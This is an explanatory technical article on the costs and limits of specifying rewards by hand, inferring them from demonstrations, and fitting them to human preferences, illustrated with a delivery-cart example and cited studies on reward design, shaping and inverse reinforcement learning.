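# The cost and limits of learning reward models from demonstrations and preferences

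## What a reward function is and three ways to obtain one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour. The system acts, a rule called the reward function gives a number to each step or outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to increase the total. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots and language models. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research reports results on established benchmarks, which come with a reward function. For other tasks, people have to write the function by hand, infer it from demonstrations of good behaviour, or fit it to answers about which of two behaviours is better.

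### Terms and a running example

A small delivery cart drives itself from a depot to customers' doors. At any moment, its *state* is its position, its speed and who is nearby. It takes an *action*, such as turning left at a junction, and arrives in a new state. It chooses its actions by a rule called its *policy*, which reinforcement learning trains. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define a policy as a map from each state to a probability for each action, so the cart need not always make the same turn at the same junction. A *trajectory* is one recorded course of behaviour from start to end, which for the cart is a single delivery trip and for a language model is one response to a prompt.

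The *reward function* takes a step of the trajectory (the state, the action and the state that follows) and returns a number. The *return* is the sum of these numbers over the whole trajectory. Since traffic varies and the policy may be partly random, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return. Many algorithms also give less weight to later rewards, which is called discounting. The cart example leaves discounting out, as Knox and colleagues do for tasks with a definite end.

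The cart's owner cares about the time a delivery takes, the lawn the cart drives over, and how often it passes close to people. Each of these measured quantities is a *reward feature*, and the owner combines them into a cost:

cost = minutes + a × (metres of lawn crossed) + b × (close passes to people)

The reward is the cost multiplied by −1, so maximising the reward is the same as minimising the cost, which is what engineers in motion planning and control theory usually do. The numbers a and b are *coefficients*, which many papers call weights. This owner's true coefficients are a = 0.5 and b = 4. Since each minute adds 1 to the cost, the owner would accept half a minute's delay to spare a metre of lawn and four minutes' delay to avoid one close pass.

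| Map | Route | Minutes | Metres of lawn | Close passes | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | B | 6 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | C | 5 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| 2 | D | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | E | 12 | 40 | 0 | 32 |

The right choices are A on Map 1 and D on Map 2. Both happen to be the slowest route on their map. With five routes, anyone can do the sums on paper, but a real cart needs a trained policy because it faces far too many possible trips to list.

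Each step has its own reward. Suppose route C takes five one-minute steps, three of which include a close pass. The reward is −1 for a step without a close pass and −5 for a step with one, so the return is −2 − 15 = −17.

A reward of this shape is usually written r = w·φ, where φ is the list of feature values on a step, w is the list of coefficients, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its coefficient and adding the results. For the cart, w = (−1, −0.5, −4). Because the calculation uses only multiplication and addition, one can total the features first and apply the coefficients once at the end. Route B has feature totals (6, 20, 0), which gives −6 − 10 − 0 = −16. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, represent every trajectory by such totals and discard the list of individual moves. Two trips with the same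 totals therefore receive the same return, whatever else differs between them.

Only the ratios between coefficients matter. Doubling all three of the cart's coefficients changes the costs on Map 1 to 20, 32 and 34 but keeps the routes in the same order. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use this fact to reduce the number of unknowns from n to n − 1 when there are n features. The cart's formula can therefore fix the coefficient on minutes at 1 and leave only a and b to find.

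A linear formula can express much of what people care about because its features can be as complicated as the designer likes. For example, if the owner minds the first wheel mark on a lawn far more than the twentieth, the designer can include a feature that records whether the cart touched the lawn at all. Shi and Knox defend the linear form for this reason, and because it keeps the computation feasible and lets people read the result. The alternative is to let a neural network compute the reward directly from what the system observes. This removes the need to choose features, but people can no longer look up how much the reward falls for each metre of lawn crossed.

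### The reward function and the true objective

The owner's coefficients in the table represent, by stipulation, the *true objective*, which is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward function is the rule the training algorithm uses, and it may differ from the true objective. If a programmer rewards speed alone, the ranking on Map 1 becomes C, B, A, the reverse of the owner's, and on Map 2 the cart takes route E across 40 metres of grass. Training would still succeed as measured by this reward function, because the return would be as high as possible.

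One way to measure the mismatch is to count how often the reward function orders pairs of trajectories as a person would. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind, which runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete disagreement. The speed-only reward would score −1 on Map 1, where it reverses the person's order for all three pairs.

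Such a score requires a comparison with somebody's true preferences, which are hard to determine. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that although they can both drive competently, they do not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. They suggest that a driver is perhaps maximising "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but hard to express as a function of states that a learning algorithm can detect.

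For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. They add that the true objective belongs to many people, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and residents, and that the balance between their interests can vary by region. The cart example simplifies this by assuming one owner with fixed coefficients, though the people whose lawns the cart crosses would probably choose a value of a above 0.5.

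Experimenters often avoid this difficulty by simulating the person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for instance, hide a ground-truth reward function from the learning method, use it to generate preferences between trajectories, and then check how closely the learned reward and the hidden one agree in ranking 500 trajectories. This lets them measure the error exactly, but it assumes a person whose objective is fixed and can be fully expressed as a reward function. A good result is therefore weaker evidence about real people than readers might infer from the precision of the numbers.

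### Three routes to a reward function

Writing a reward by hand takes expertise. The designer has to turn vague aims into things that sensors can measure and then decide how much weight each one gets. In Shi and Knox's driving example, a designer starts with aims such as avoiding traffic and tolls, asks why each one matters, and arrives at time and money. These are measured as trip duration in seconds and trip cost in dollars. The designer chooses the coefficients last. In a popular practice task called Lunar Lander, where a policy must set a spacecraft down between two flags, the standard reward combines eight features with coefficients on very different scales. Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people to tune those coefficients, all of whom used reinforcement learning in their work and held a master's degree or a doctorate. Shi and Knox consider reward design still largely a task for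 experts, and even experts mostly work by trial and error. The cart's owner would have to come up with the numbers 0.5 and 4 unaided.

Demonstrations instead require the owner to perform the task well. They drive the cart along route A on Map 1 and route D on Map 2, and an algorithm looks for coefficients that make those routes the best choices. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell (2000) define in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng compare it to teaching a young adult to drive, which is much easier to do by showing than by stating a reward function.

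A learned reward can still apply in situations where copying the demonstrated actions would fail. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where blindly following the expert's path would not work because the pattern of traffic is different each time. Similarly, a record of the cart's turns on route A is useless on Map 2, whereas a penalty for crossing lawn applies on every map. But learning from demonstrations requires somebody who can do the task well. Roy notes that good demonstrations may be expensive and demand great proficiency, and for some systems, such as a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, no person can give them at all.

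That robot is the example with which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, motivate the route through comparisons, which asks only for judgement. A person who cannot do a backflip, or make a simulated robot do one, can still say which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward that the current reward model predicts.
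2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A fitting procedure adjusts the *reward model*, here a set of neural networks, to agree with the answers so far.

The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one option depends only on the difference between the two options' scores. The whole procedure, from human judgements to a reward model to a trained policy, is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

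In the cart example, the owner might compare routes B and C and pick B. A learner that trusts this answer can conclude that 6 + 20a is less than 5 + 3b, which rules out some combinations of a and b but leaves many others. The owner never has to state a coefficient or touch the controls, but each answer carries little information, and there must be a pair of trips to compare.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists another route, learning from examples of the desired end state. The routes can also be combined. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes preference learning for robots that starts from a prior reward, which may be a hand-written weighted sum of features, a rule from a language model, or the output of inverse reinforcement learning.

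### Four kinds of cost

Claims that one way of obtaining a reward function takes fewer resources than another are often about a single kind of resource, but a method can use little of one kind and a lot of the others. Four kinds are worth distinguishing.

*Expert time* is time spent by people who understand both the task and the learning algorithm. Writing a reward by hand takes mostly expert time. The other two methods take less, but experts still have to build the system, choose its inputs and notice when the result is wrong.

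*Human data* means the demonstrations or comparisons. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and asked them to compare clips, which took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average. Each task needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. A demonstration takes longer to produce than a comparison and requires someone who can do the task.

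*Interaction with the environment* is the experience the system collects by acting, in the world or in a simulator. Christiano and colleagues say such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score. They therefore used a reward model in place of the person, who gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the interactions. This combined a few hours of human judgement with a very large amount of simulated practice. Such practice is harmless in a video game, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that it can be expensive or dangerous for a humanoid robot. Comparisons make the problem worse because they need bad trajectories as well as good ones. The cart has to drive route C, including the close passes, before its owner can watch a recording of the route and reject it.

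*Computation* is the machine time for fitting the reward and training policies against it. In every round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guesses the reward's coefficients, solves a complete reinforcement learning problem to find the best policy for them, and compares that policy with the expert's behaviour before guessing again. Hand design has a similar loop, in which a person revises the reward. Roy observes that each revision requires training a system to convergence before the designer can see its effect. Learned rewards also require computation whenever they are evaluated, and *RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, lists among their drawbacks that large reward models are computationally demanding to evaluate in parallel simulators.

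The four costs also affect one another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that when training a policy takes a long time, a team will want to update it rarely and so will collect comparisons in larger batches, which may raise the number of human answers it needs. Their own method instead asks for preferences between imagined trajectories, which are lists of feature totals drawn from plausible ranges, so it obtains a reward function without taking any steps in the environment. For example, it could ask the cart's owner to choose between a ten-minute trip that crosses no lawn and a six-minute trip that crosses twenty metres of it. However, the answers in their experiments came from a hidden reward function or a language model, so how well people can answer such questions is still an open question. Training the cart to act on the resulting reward would still take practice in the street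 or a simulator.

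## Writing a reward by hand: choosing features and tuning coefficients

A designer who writes a reward by hand chooses the features, sets a coefficient on each, trains a policy, watches how it behaves, and revises whatever seems to be at fault. They repeat this until the behaviour looks right, so the result depends on which situations they happened to watch.

### Tuning the cart

The cart's owner starts on Map 1 with low guesses for the two unknown coefficients, a = 0.1 for each metre of lawn and b = 1.5 for each close pass. The trained cart takes route B, across 20 metres of lawn. The owner raises a to 0.3, and the cart switches to route C, which passes close to people three times. The owner then raises b to 2, and the cart takes route A, the one the owner wanted.

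| a | b | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 10 | 8 | 9.5 | B |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 10 | 12 | 9.5 | C |
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 11 | A |

The owner stops tuning here, although their true coefficients are 0.5 and 4. On Map 2 the tuned reward gives route D a cost of 30 and route E a cost of 12 + 0.3 × 40 = 24, so the cart takes E and crosses 40 metres of lawn. Watching the cart on Map 1 for longer would not have revealed the problem, because route A has the lowest cost there for any a above 0.2 and any b above about 1.67. On Map 2, D has a lower cost than E only if a is above 0.45, so with any a between 0.2 and 0.45 the cart takes the right route on Map 1 and the wrong one on Map 2.

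Trying more maps would narrow down the coefficients, but tuning can't make up for a missing feature. Suppose Map 1 also has a four-minute route through a flower bed, with no lawn and no people on it. The formula has no term for flowers, so only the four minutes count against this route, and it beats every other, since even C takes five minutes before any penalty. Raising a and b doesn't help, because the route contains neither of the things they penalise. The owner has to notice the crushed flowers, give the cart a way to detect flower beds, add a feature for them, and start tuning again with three coefficients. Knox and colleagues treat a missing feature as a warning sign because an outcome left out of a reward function has no effect on the reward.

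### How practitioners tune, and what goes wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small simulated task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers drew each number from nine values between −1 and 1, threw out the combinations that plainly rewarded the wrong behaviour, and trained agents on the 5,196 that remained.

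Booth and colleagues then ranked the reward functions by how long the resulting agents stayed fed, and found that the rankings barely agreed across different training settings. Changing the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8 gave two rankings with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For two different learning rates, the correlation was 0.11. A designer who tunes a reward by watching one algorithm with one set of settings may therefore end up with a reward that works only for that combination, which Booth and colleagues call *overfitting* the reward function. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, since the reward favours the one it was tuned on.

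Checking for the problem is slow even on a grid this small. With algorithms based on neural networks, each agent took between 3 and 11 minutes to train, so Booth and colleagues cut the number of reward functions from 5,196 to 107. Most of the rankings were again unrelated. The clearest exception was between two algorithms, PPO and A2C, whose rankings had a correlation of 0.25.

Booth and colleagues also gave the task to 30 people from four American research universities, who had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. They describe the participants as experts, though seven were advanced undergraduates and most of the rest were doctoral students. Of the 30, 53 per cent submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that for some placement of the food and water, the best policy under that reward was not the intended one. The rewards worked in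 83 per cent of cases when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. The cart's reward failed in the same way on Map 2. Booth and colleagues point to a tool by He and Dragan (2021) that helps by showing designers environments where their reward encourages the wrong behaviour.

Overfitting was common too. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had tried but not submitted a function that did clearly better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly lenient test, since one algorithm was enough. It is more worrying that more than half failed to encode the task, because no choice of algorithm can fix a reward whose best policy is wrong.

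### Why scoring each step by its goodness fails

Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and 83 per cent described choosing reward values by ranking how good each state was. One gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, the best state, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, the worst. The participant thought quenching thirst mattered more than being fed, and so gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. This ranking is understandable, because the agent has to drink before it can eat, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink for ever instead of eating.

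This happens because the algorithm maximises the total reward. At the water, the agent collects 0.3 on almost every step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller grid, and thirst returns after ten steps, which is the average. The agent collects 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way and 1 for a single step of eating, then loses about 9 walking back thirsty, for a total of about −5.3. Staying at the water for the same 19 steps gives a positive total, even with an occasional −1 when the agent gets thirsty. The designer therefore has to consider how many steps the agent will spend in each state as well as how good the state is. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned this.

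A much simpler reward, 1 for every fed step and 0 otherwise, encodes the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of the participants added something to it.

The cart's formula subtracts reward for every minute, so the cart gains nothing by loitering. If the owner instead gave it +1 for each minute in which it crossed no lawn and passed nobody too closely, it would score higher by circling the depot all day than by making any delivery.

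People without training in AI do not necessarily do worse at this, at least on simple tasks. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of a robot or a self-driving car and asked them to fill in a table of scores that would produce the same behaviour, and to write a goal, meaning a list of facts that should be true at the end. About 47 per cent of the rewards were correct, against 18 per cent of the goals. The usual mistake with goals was to include something that was true only midway, such as the robot holding a suitcase it later put down. In two follow-up studies the gap disappeared. With clearer videos, five people got 73 per cent of goals and 67 per cent of rewards right, and in a variant that scored only states, 15 people got 67 per cent of each right.

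In the main study, writing rewards still took about 80 per cent longer than writing goals, and most participants found goals easier and more intuitive. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the tasks were easier than real reward design. Nothing happened by chance, and the researchers supplied the six or seven facts in each task, so participants never had to choose the features, which is the step where the cart's owner overlooked the flower bed.

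### Rewards for self-driving cars

The artificial task and the one-hour limit could explain the results in Hungry-Thirsty. Knox and colleagues looked instead at 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten in detail. Eight teams told them how they had designed their reward, and all eight had written a weighted sum of features, then adjusted the coefficients or the features by trial and error until the policy seemed satisfactory.

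Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four in the table means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

| Check | Question | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 2 more |
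| Preference order | Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does it accept? | All 9 accept more than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Loopholes | Does the trained policy exploit it? | One mild case, a car that hugs the centre of the track |
| Missing features | Does it ignore something people care about? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
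| Redundant features | Does it count one outcome twice? | No count; collision and repair penalties can overlap |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune it on the agent's performance? | Yes for all 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem? | Yes in 9 of 10 papers |

The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but if a reward gives points for progress and its collision penalty is too low, the car that crashes scores higher. For instance, if a car gains 1 point for every 100 metres and loses 5 for a crash, a car that crashes after one kilometre scores 5 points and a parked car scores 0.

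A reward can pass this check and still make far too much danger worth risking. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Driving that ends in a crash one time in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. The break-even point is one crash in every six trips. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for nine published rewards. They estimated that even under the strictest, driving would be worthwhile for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard, but the others did no better.

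Knox and colleagues accept that a heavy collision penalty can teach an unskilled policy never to move. To avoid this without changing the true reward, they suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Reward shaping and its one safe form

The 13 papers in the top row of the table reward behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. Designers add these hints because the true objective often gives the algorithm little to learn from. For example, much of the value of a drive comes from reaching the destination, which an untrained policy rarely does. Adding reward for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*.

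A shaping term that usually encourages good behavior can discourage it in important situations. For example, Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They examined eight of the 13 papers closely and found that none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed which policy was best.

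Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to add hints without changing the best policy. In their method, *potential-based shaping*, the designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. The reward r for a step from state s to state s′ then becomes

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for the cart. Let the cart's potential be minus its distance from the door in hundreds of metres. Starting a kilometre away, it has a potential of −10. Moving 100 metres closer earns −9 − (−10) = 1 point, and moving back again loses that point. Over a complete trip the intermediate potentials cancel and only the last minus the first remains, which is 0 − (−10) = 10. Every route from the depot to this door gets the same 10 extra points, so their order cannot change.

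For discounted tasks that never end, Muslimani and colleagues use the same cancellation to show that shaping lowers every average return by the average potential of the starting state. They also prove that every choice of potential is guaranteed to preserve the order only if the trajectories being compared share the same distribution of starting states. The cart's trips meet this condition because they all start from one depot.

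Ad hoc shaping lacks the guarantee because nothing makes the extra rewards cancel out. Suppose the owner gives the cart 3 points for every 100 metres it moves towards the door and takes nothing away when it moves back. If 100 metres takes a minute, each round trip loses 2 points for time and earns 3, so the cart can go back and forth forever without making a delivery. Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole of this kind, in which an agent moves in circles to collect reward for progress. Less obvious cases may be worse in practice. Shaping can speed up learning while lowering the quality of the best policy it can lead to, and a designer who sees only the faster learning will think the shaping helped.

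Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, including any mistakes in it. If the original reward favors driving the cart through the flower bed, the shaped reward will too, and the cart might learn to do it sooner.

### Scoring a reward before training on it

A designer can find some mistakes without training anything by computing the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward matches a person's preferences on a scale from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is the number of pairs ranked the same way by the reward and the person, minus the number ranked in opposite ways, divided by the total. In the driving example with returns of 10, 0 and −50, a person would rank a safe trip first, then staying parked, then driving with a one-in-ten chance of a crash, and a certain crash last. The reward reverses the middle two, so it matches the person's ranking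 on five of the six pairs and scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. The practitioners picked the one that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93 per cent when they also saw the score, and 95 per cent when a plot of the rankings was added. The ranking used to compute the score came from the task's own performance measure, not from a person, so it contained no human mistakes. The comparison also left out the time needed to produce such a ranking.

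Tuning coefficients from scratch is harder than choosing between two finished functions. In the 2026 Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, the 11 participants tuned the coefficients to match the preferences of an expert, who was one of the researchers. All of them saw the expert's choices on 15 pairs of clips and the return their current coefficients gave each clip. Six participants also saw the alignment score, updated after every change. Policies trained on those six participants' final rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 20 per cent for the five who did not see the score.

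The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the sample is tiny. Of the five people without the score, four produced rewards that never led to a touchdown on the pad, including one that gave crashing a coefficient of +20. The fifth person's reward had a success rate of 99 per cent and accounts for all of that group's average. In the group with the score, success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. A higher score did not always mean a better reward. One participant reached a score of 0.73 but a success rate of 17 per cent, while another reached 0.62 and succeeded every time.

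The score did little to reduce the number of adjustments, which averaged 44 with it and 50 without, although participants who had it reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. They could see the effect of each adjustment without training a policy. Muslimani and colleagues note that most other design tools do require this training, including those in which a language model writes the reward. Because so much manual work remained, they then trained reward models directly on the score.

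### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, accept that the designer will make mistakes and change what the system does with the formula. Their system treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, as judged by the true objective, in the environments they had in mind:

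P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of coefficients the designer wrote, and w\* is the list of true ones. φ̃ is the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, and β is how good the designer is assumed to be at choosing coefficients. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w\*.

For the cart, the owner's tuned values of a = 0.3 and b = 2 produce route A on Map 1, but so would many other values, so the cart should allow for the true value of a being 0.5 or even 1. On Map 2, route E costs 24 if a is 0.3 but 52 if a is 1, whereas route D costs 30 either way. A cart that plans cautiously takes D, which is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a similar example, in which a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. If the robot follows the written reward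 literally, it drives into the lava. With inverse reward design, it treats the reward as uninformative about lava and goes round it.

This caution takes a lot of computation. To turn the formula into a probability, the system has to consider every other reward the designer might have written and solve a planning problem for each to find the resulting behaviour. That is infeasible when there are many candidates, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. One treats the behaviour produced by the written reward as a set of expert demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning. The system also needs a model of the environments in which the designer worked. Caution has another drawback, since a cart that avoids every unfamiliar surface will also avoid a harmless new path.

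*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same kind of inference to save the designer work. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the algorithm looks for true coefficients that explain them all. The cart's owner could keep a = 0.3 and b = 2 for Map 1 and write a = 0.5 for Map 2. Getting Map 1 right requires an a above 0.2 and a b above 1.67, and getting Map 2 right requires an a above 0.45, so the two rewards together make values that work on both maps more likely. The owner avoids the frustration of fixing one map and breaking another, which usually comes with tuning a single reward.

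Ratner and colleagues tested this on a navigation task in a grid world, with 30 people recruited online, and on a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing one reward for all of them at once. The gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible in new environments was also 69.8 per cent smaller. In the grid study, though, participants were trying to reproduce a path they had been shown, so they did not have to decide what they wanted. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise the two methods performed about equally. The inference again requires solving many planning problems. It also uses a fixed list of features, so if flower beds are not on the list, writing a separate reward for every map will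 not add them.

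## Inferring a reward from demonstrations: the method and its costs

The cart's owner can drive the routes they prefer and let an algorithm find coefficients that explain those routes, rather than choosing the numbers themselves. Someone still has to supply the list of features, but a computer does the tuning, and it has to do much more of it than the designer would.

### The loop

Inverse reinforcement learning follows the same cycle as hand tuning, with a calculation in place of the designer's impression of what went wrong:

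1. The owner drives some trips, and the algorithm adds up the features of each one.
2. The algorithm guesses the coefficients.
3. It works out how the cart would behave under that guess, by planning or by reinforcement learning.
4. It compares the feature totals of that behaviour with the totals the owner demonstrated.
5. It changes the coefficients to shrink the difference and returns to step 3.

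*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) calls step 3 the inner loop and the corrections around it the outer loop.

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method tries to make the two sets of totals agree, an approach called *feature matching*. Agreement is enough because the return depends only on the totals. If a policy averages 10 minutes, no lawn and no close passes on Map 1, as the owner does, it earns the owner's return whatever the true a and b are. The cart can therefore learn to drive well even if the algorithm never finds the right coefficients. But this reasoning covers only the listed features, and a ten-minute route through the flower bed would have the same totals as route A.

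Several mixtures of routes can share the same average totals, so matching alone doesn't determine how the cart should behave. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture that assumes the least beyond the totals, meaning the one with the highest entropy. For a cart whose moves have predictable results, this gives each route a probability that falls as its cost rises:

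P(route) = exp(−cost of route) / (sum of exp(−cost) over all routes)

### One correction on Map 1

Suppose the algorithm starts from a = 0.3 and b = 2, the values the owner reached by hand, and the owner always demonstrates route A.

| Route | Cost | Probability | Probability after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| B | 12 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| C | 11 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Under these probabilities, the average trip crosses 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 metres of lawn and includes about 0.73 close passes. The owner's trips include no lawn and no close passes.

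To correct the coefficients, the algorithm computes how the log-probability of the demonstrated route, −cost(A) − log(sum of exp(−cost)), changes with each one. The slope with respect to a is the model's expected lawn minus the demonstrated lawn, or 1.8 − 0. For b it is 0.73 − 0. In terms of the reward r = w·φ, where the coefficients have the opposite sign, the slope is the demonstrated feature totals minus the model's expected totals. The algorithm then adds a small multiple of each slope to its coefficient. With a step size of 0.05, a rises to 0.39 and b to about 2.04, and the probability of route A rises from 0.67 to 0.74.

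The second correction and every later one raise both coefficients again. Route A has no lawn and no close passes, but the model always gives routes B and C some probability, so the model's expected totals for lawn and close passes stay above zero. The corrections get smaller but never stop, and a and b grow without limit.

Adding Map 2 makes the first corrections much larger. With a = 0.3, the model gives route E a probability of 0.998, so the expected lawn crossing is 39.9 metres, when the owner showed none. But a still grows past its true value of 0.5. At that value, the model gives E a probability of about 12 per cent, because E's reward is only 2 lower than D's. Since the owner never takes E in the demonstrations, the method infers a stronger dislike of lawn than the owner has.

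Something outside the demonstrations therefore has to limit the coefficients. A common choice is to subtract a penalty that grows with their size. If the penalty is half of a² + b², training on Map 1 settles at about a = 0.36 and b = 1.61. Route C then has a cost of 9.8 and route A a cost of 10, so a cart that takes the lowest-cost route wrongly chooses C. With a penalty one-tenth as strong, the coefficients settle at about 0.50 and 2.47, and the cart takes A. The demonstrations don't determine how strong the penalty should be, so somebody still has to do a smaller amount of hand tuning to set it.

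### Adversarial versions

Another family of methods treats the loop as a contest between a policy and a reward picker:

min over policies π, max over rewards f, of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

Here J(π, f) is the average return of policy π under reward f, and π_E is the expert's policy. The picker chooses the reward under which the expert's return most exceeds the learner's, and the learner trains to reduce that difference. If the cart takes route C, the picker puts a heavy penalty on close passes. If the cart switches to B, the picker penalises driving on the lawn instead. Once the cart takes A, it gets the same return as its owner under every reward.

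The best-known adversarial method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Its discriminator, which learns to tell the policy's behavior from the demonstrations, can be a neural network that reads raw observations, so nobody has to specify features by hand. But training the policy and discriminator together can be unstable, as *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) points out.

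### The cost of the inner loop

Step 3 requires training or planning a whole policy for a reward that the next correction will replace. Swamy and colleagues consider this backwards because imitating an expert should be easier than reinforcement learning, yet the usual method repeatedly solves a reinforcement learning problem.

They prove that in the worst case, standard methods need a number of interactions proportional to |A|^T to get even halfway to the best possible return, where |A| is the number of available actions and T is the number of steps in a trip. If the cart has three choices at each of 20 junctions, |A|^T is 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. The worst case occurs when the learner gets no hints along the way and has to try almost every sequence of turns.

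The demonstrations show which places a good driver passes through, a hint that standard methods don't use. In "Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning", Swamy and colleagues start the learner's practice from those places. In a simulator, the cart might begin halfway along route A and learn only how to finish the trip. The number of interactions per round then grows as T³|A|²/ε², where ε is the error allowed, with a further factor that depends on the number of policies and rewards under consideration. Doubling the number of junctions multiplies this figure by eight, whereas it squares the figure for standard methods. Despite the paper's title, the learner still does some reinforcement learning, but it no longer has to search the whole map.

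This saving depends on being able to put the learner in any chosen state. Most simulators allow it, but Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to do it in the real world. The method can also produce a worse policy, because a learner that has practised only from the expert's states may handle its own early mistakes badly. In the worst case, its shortfall grows with T², compared with T for the standard method. Their practical algorithm, FILTER, therefore mixes expert starting points with ordinary ones. They tested it on five simulated control tasks with 10 runs of each, and on four of the tasks it found strong policies faster than a well-tuned GAIL-style method.

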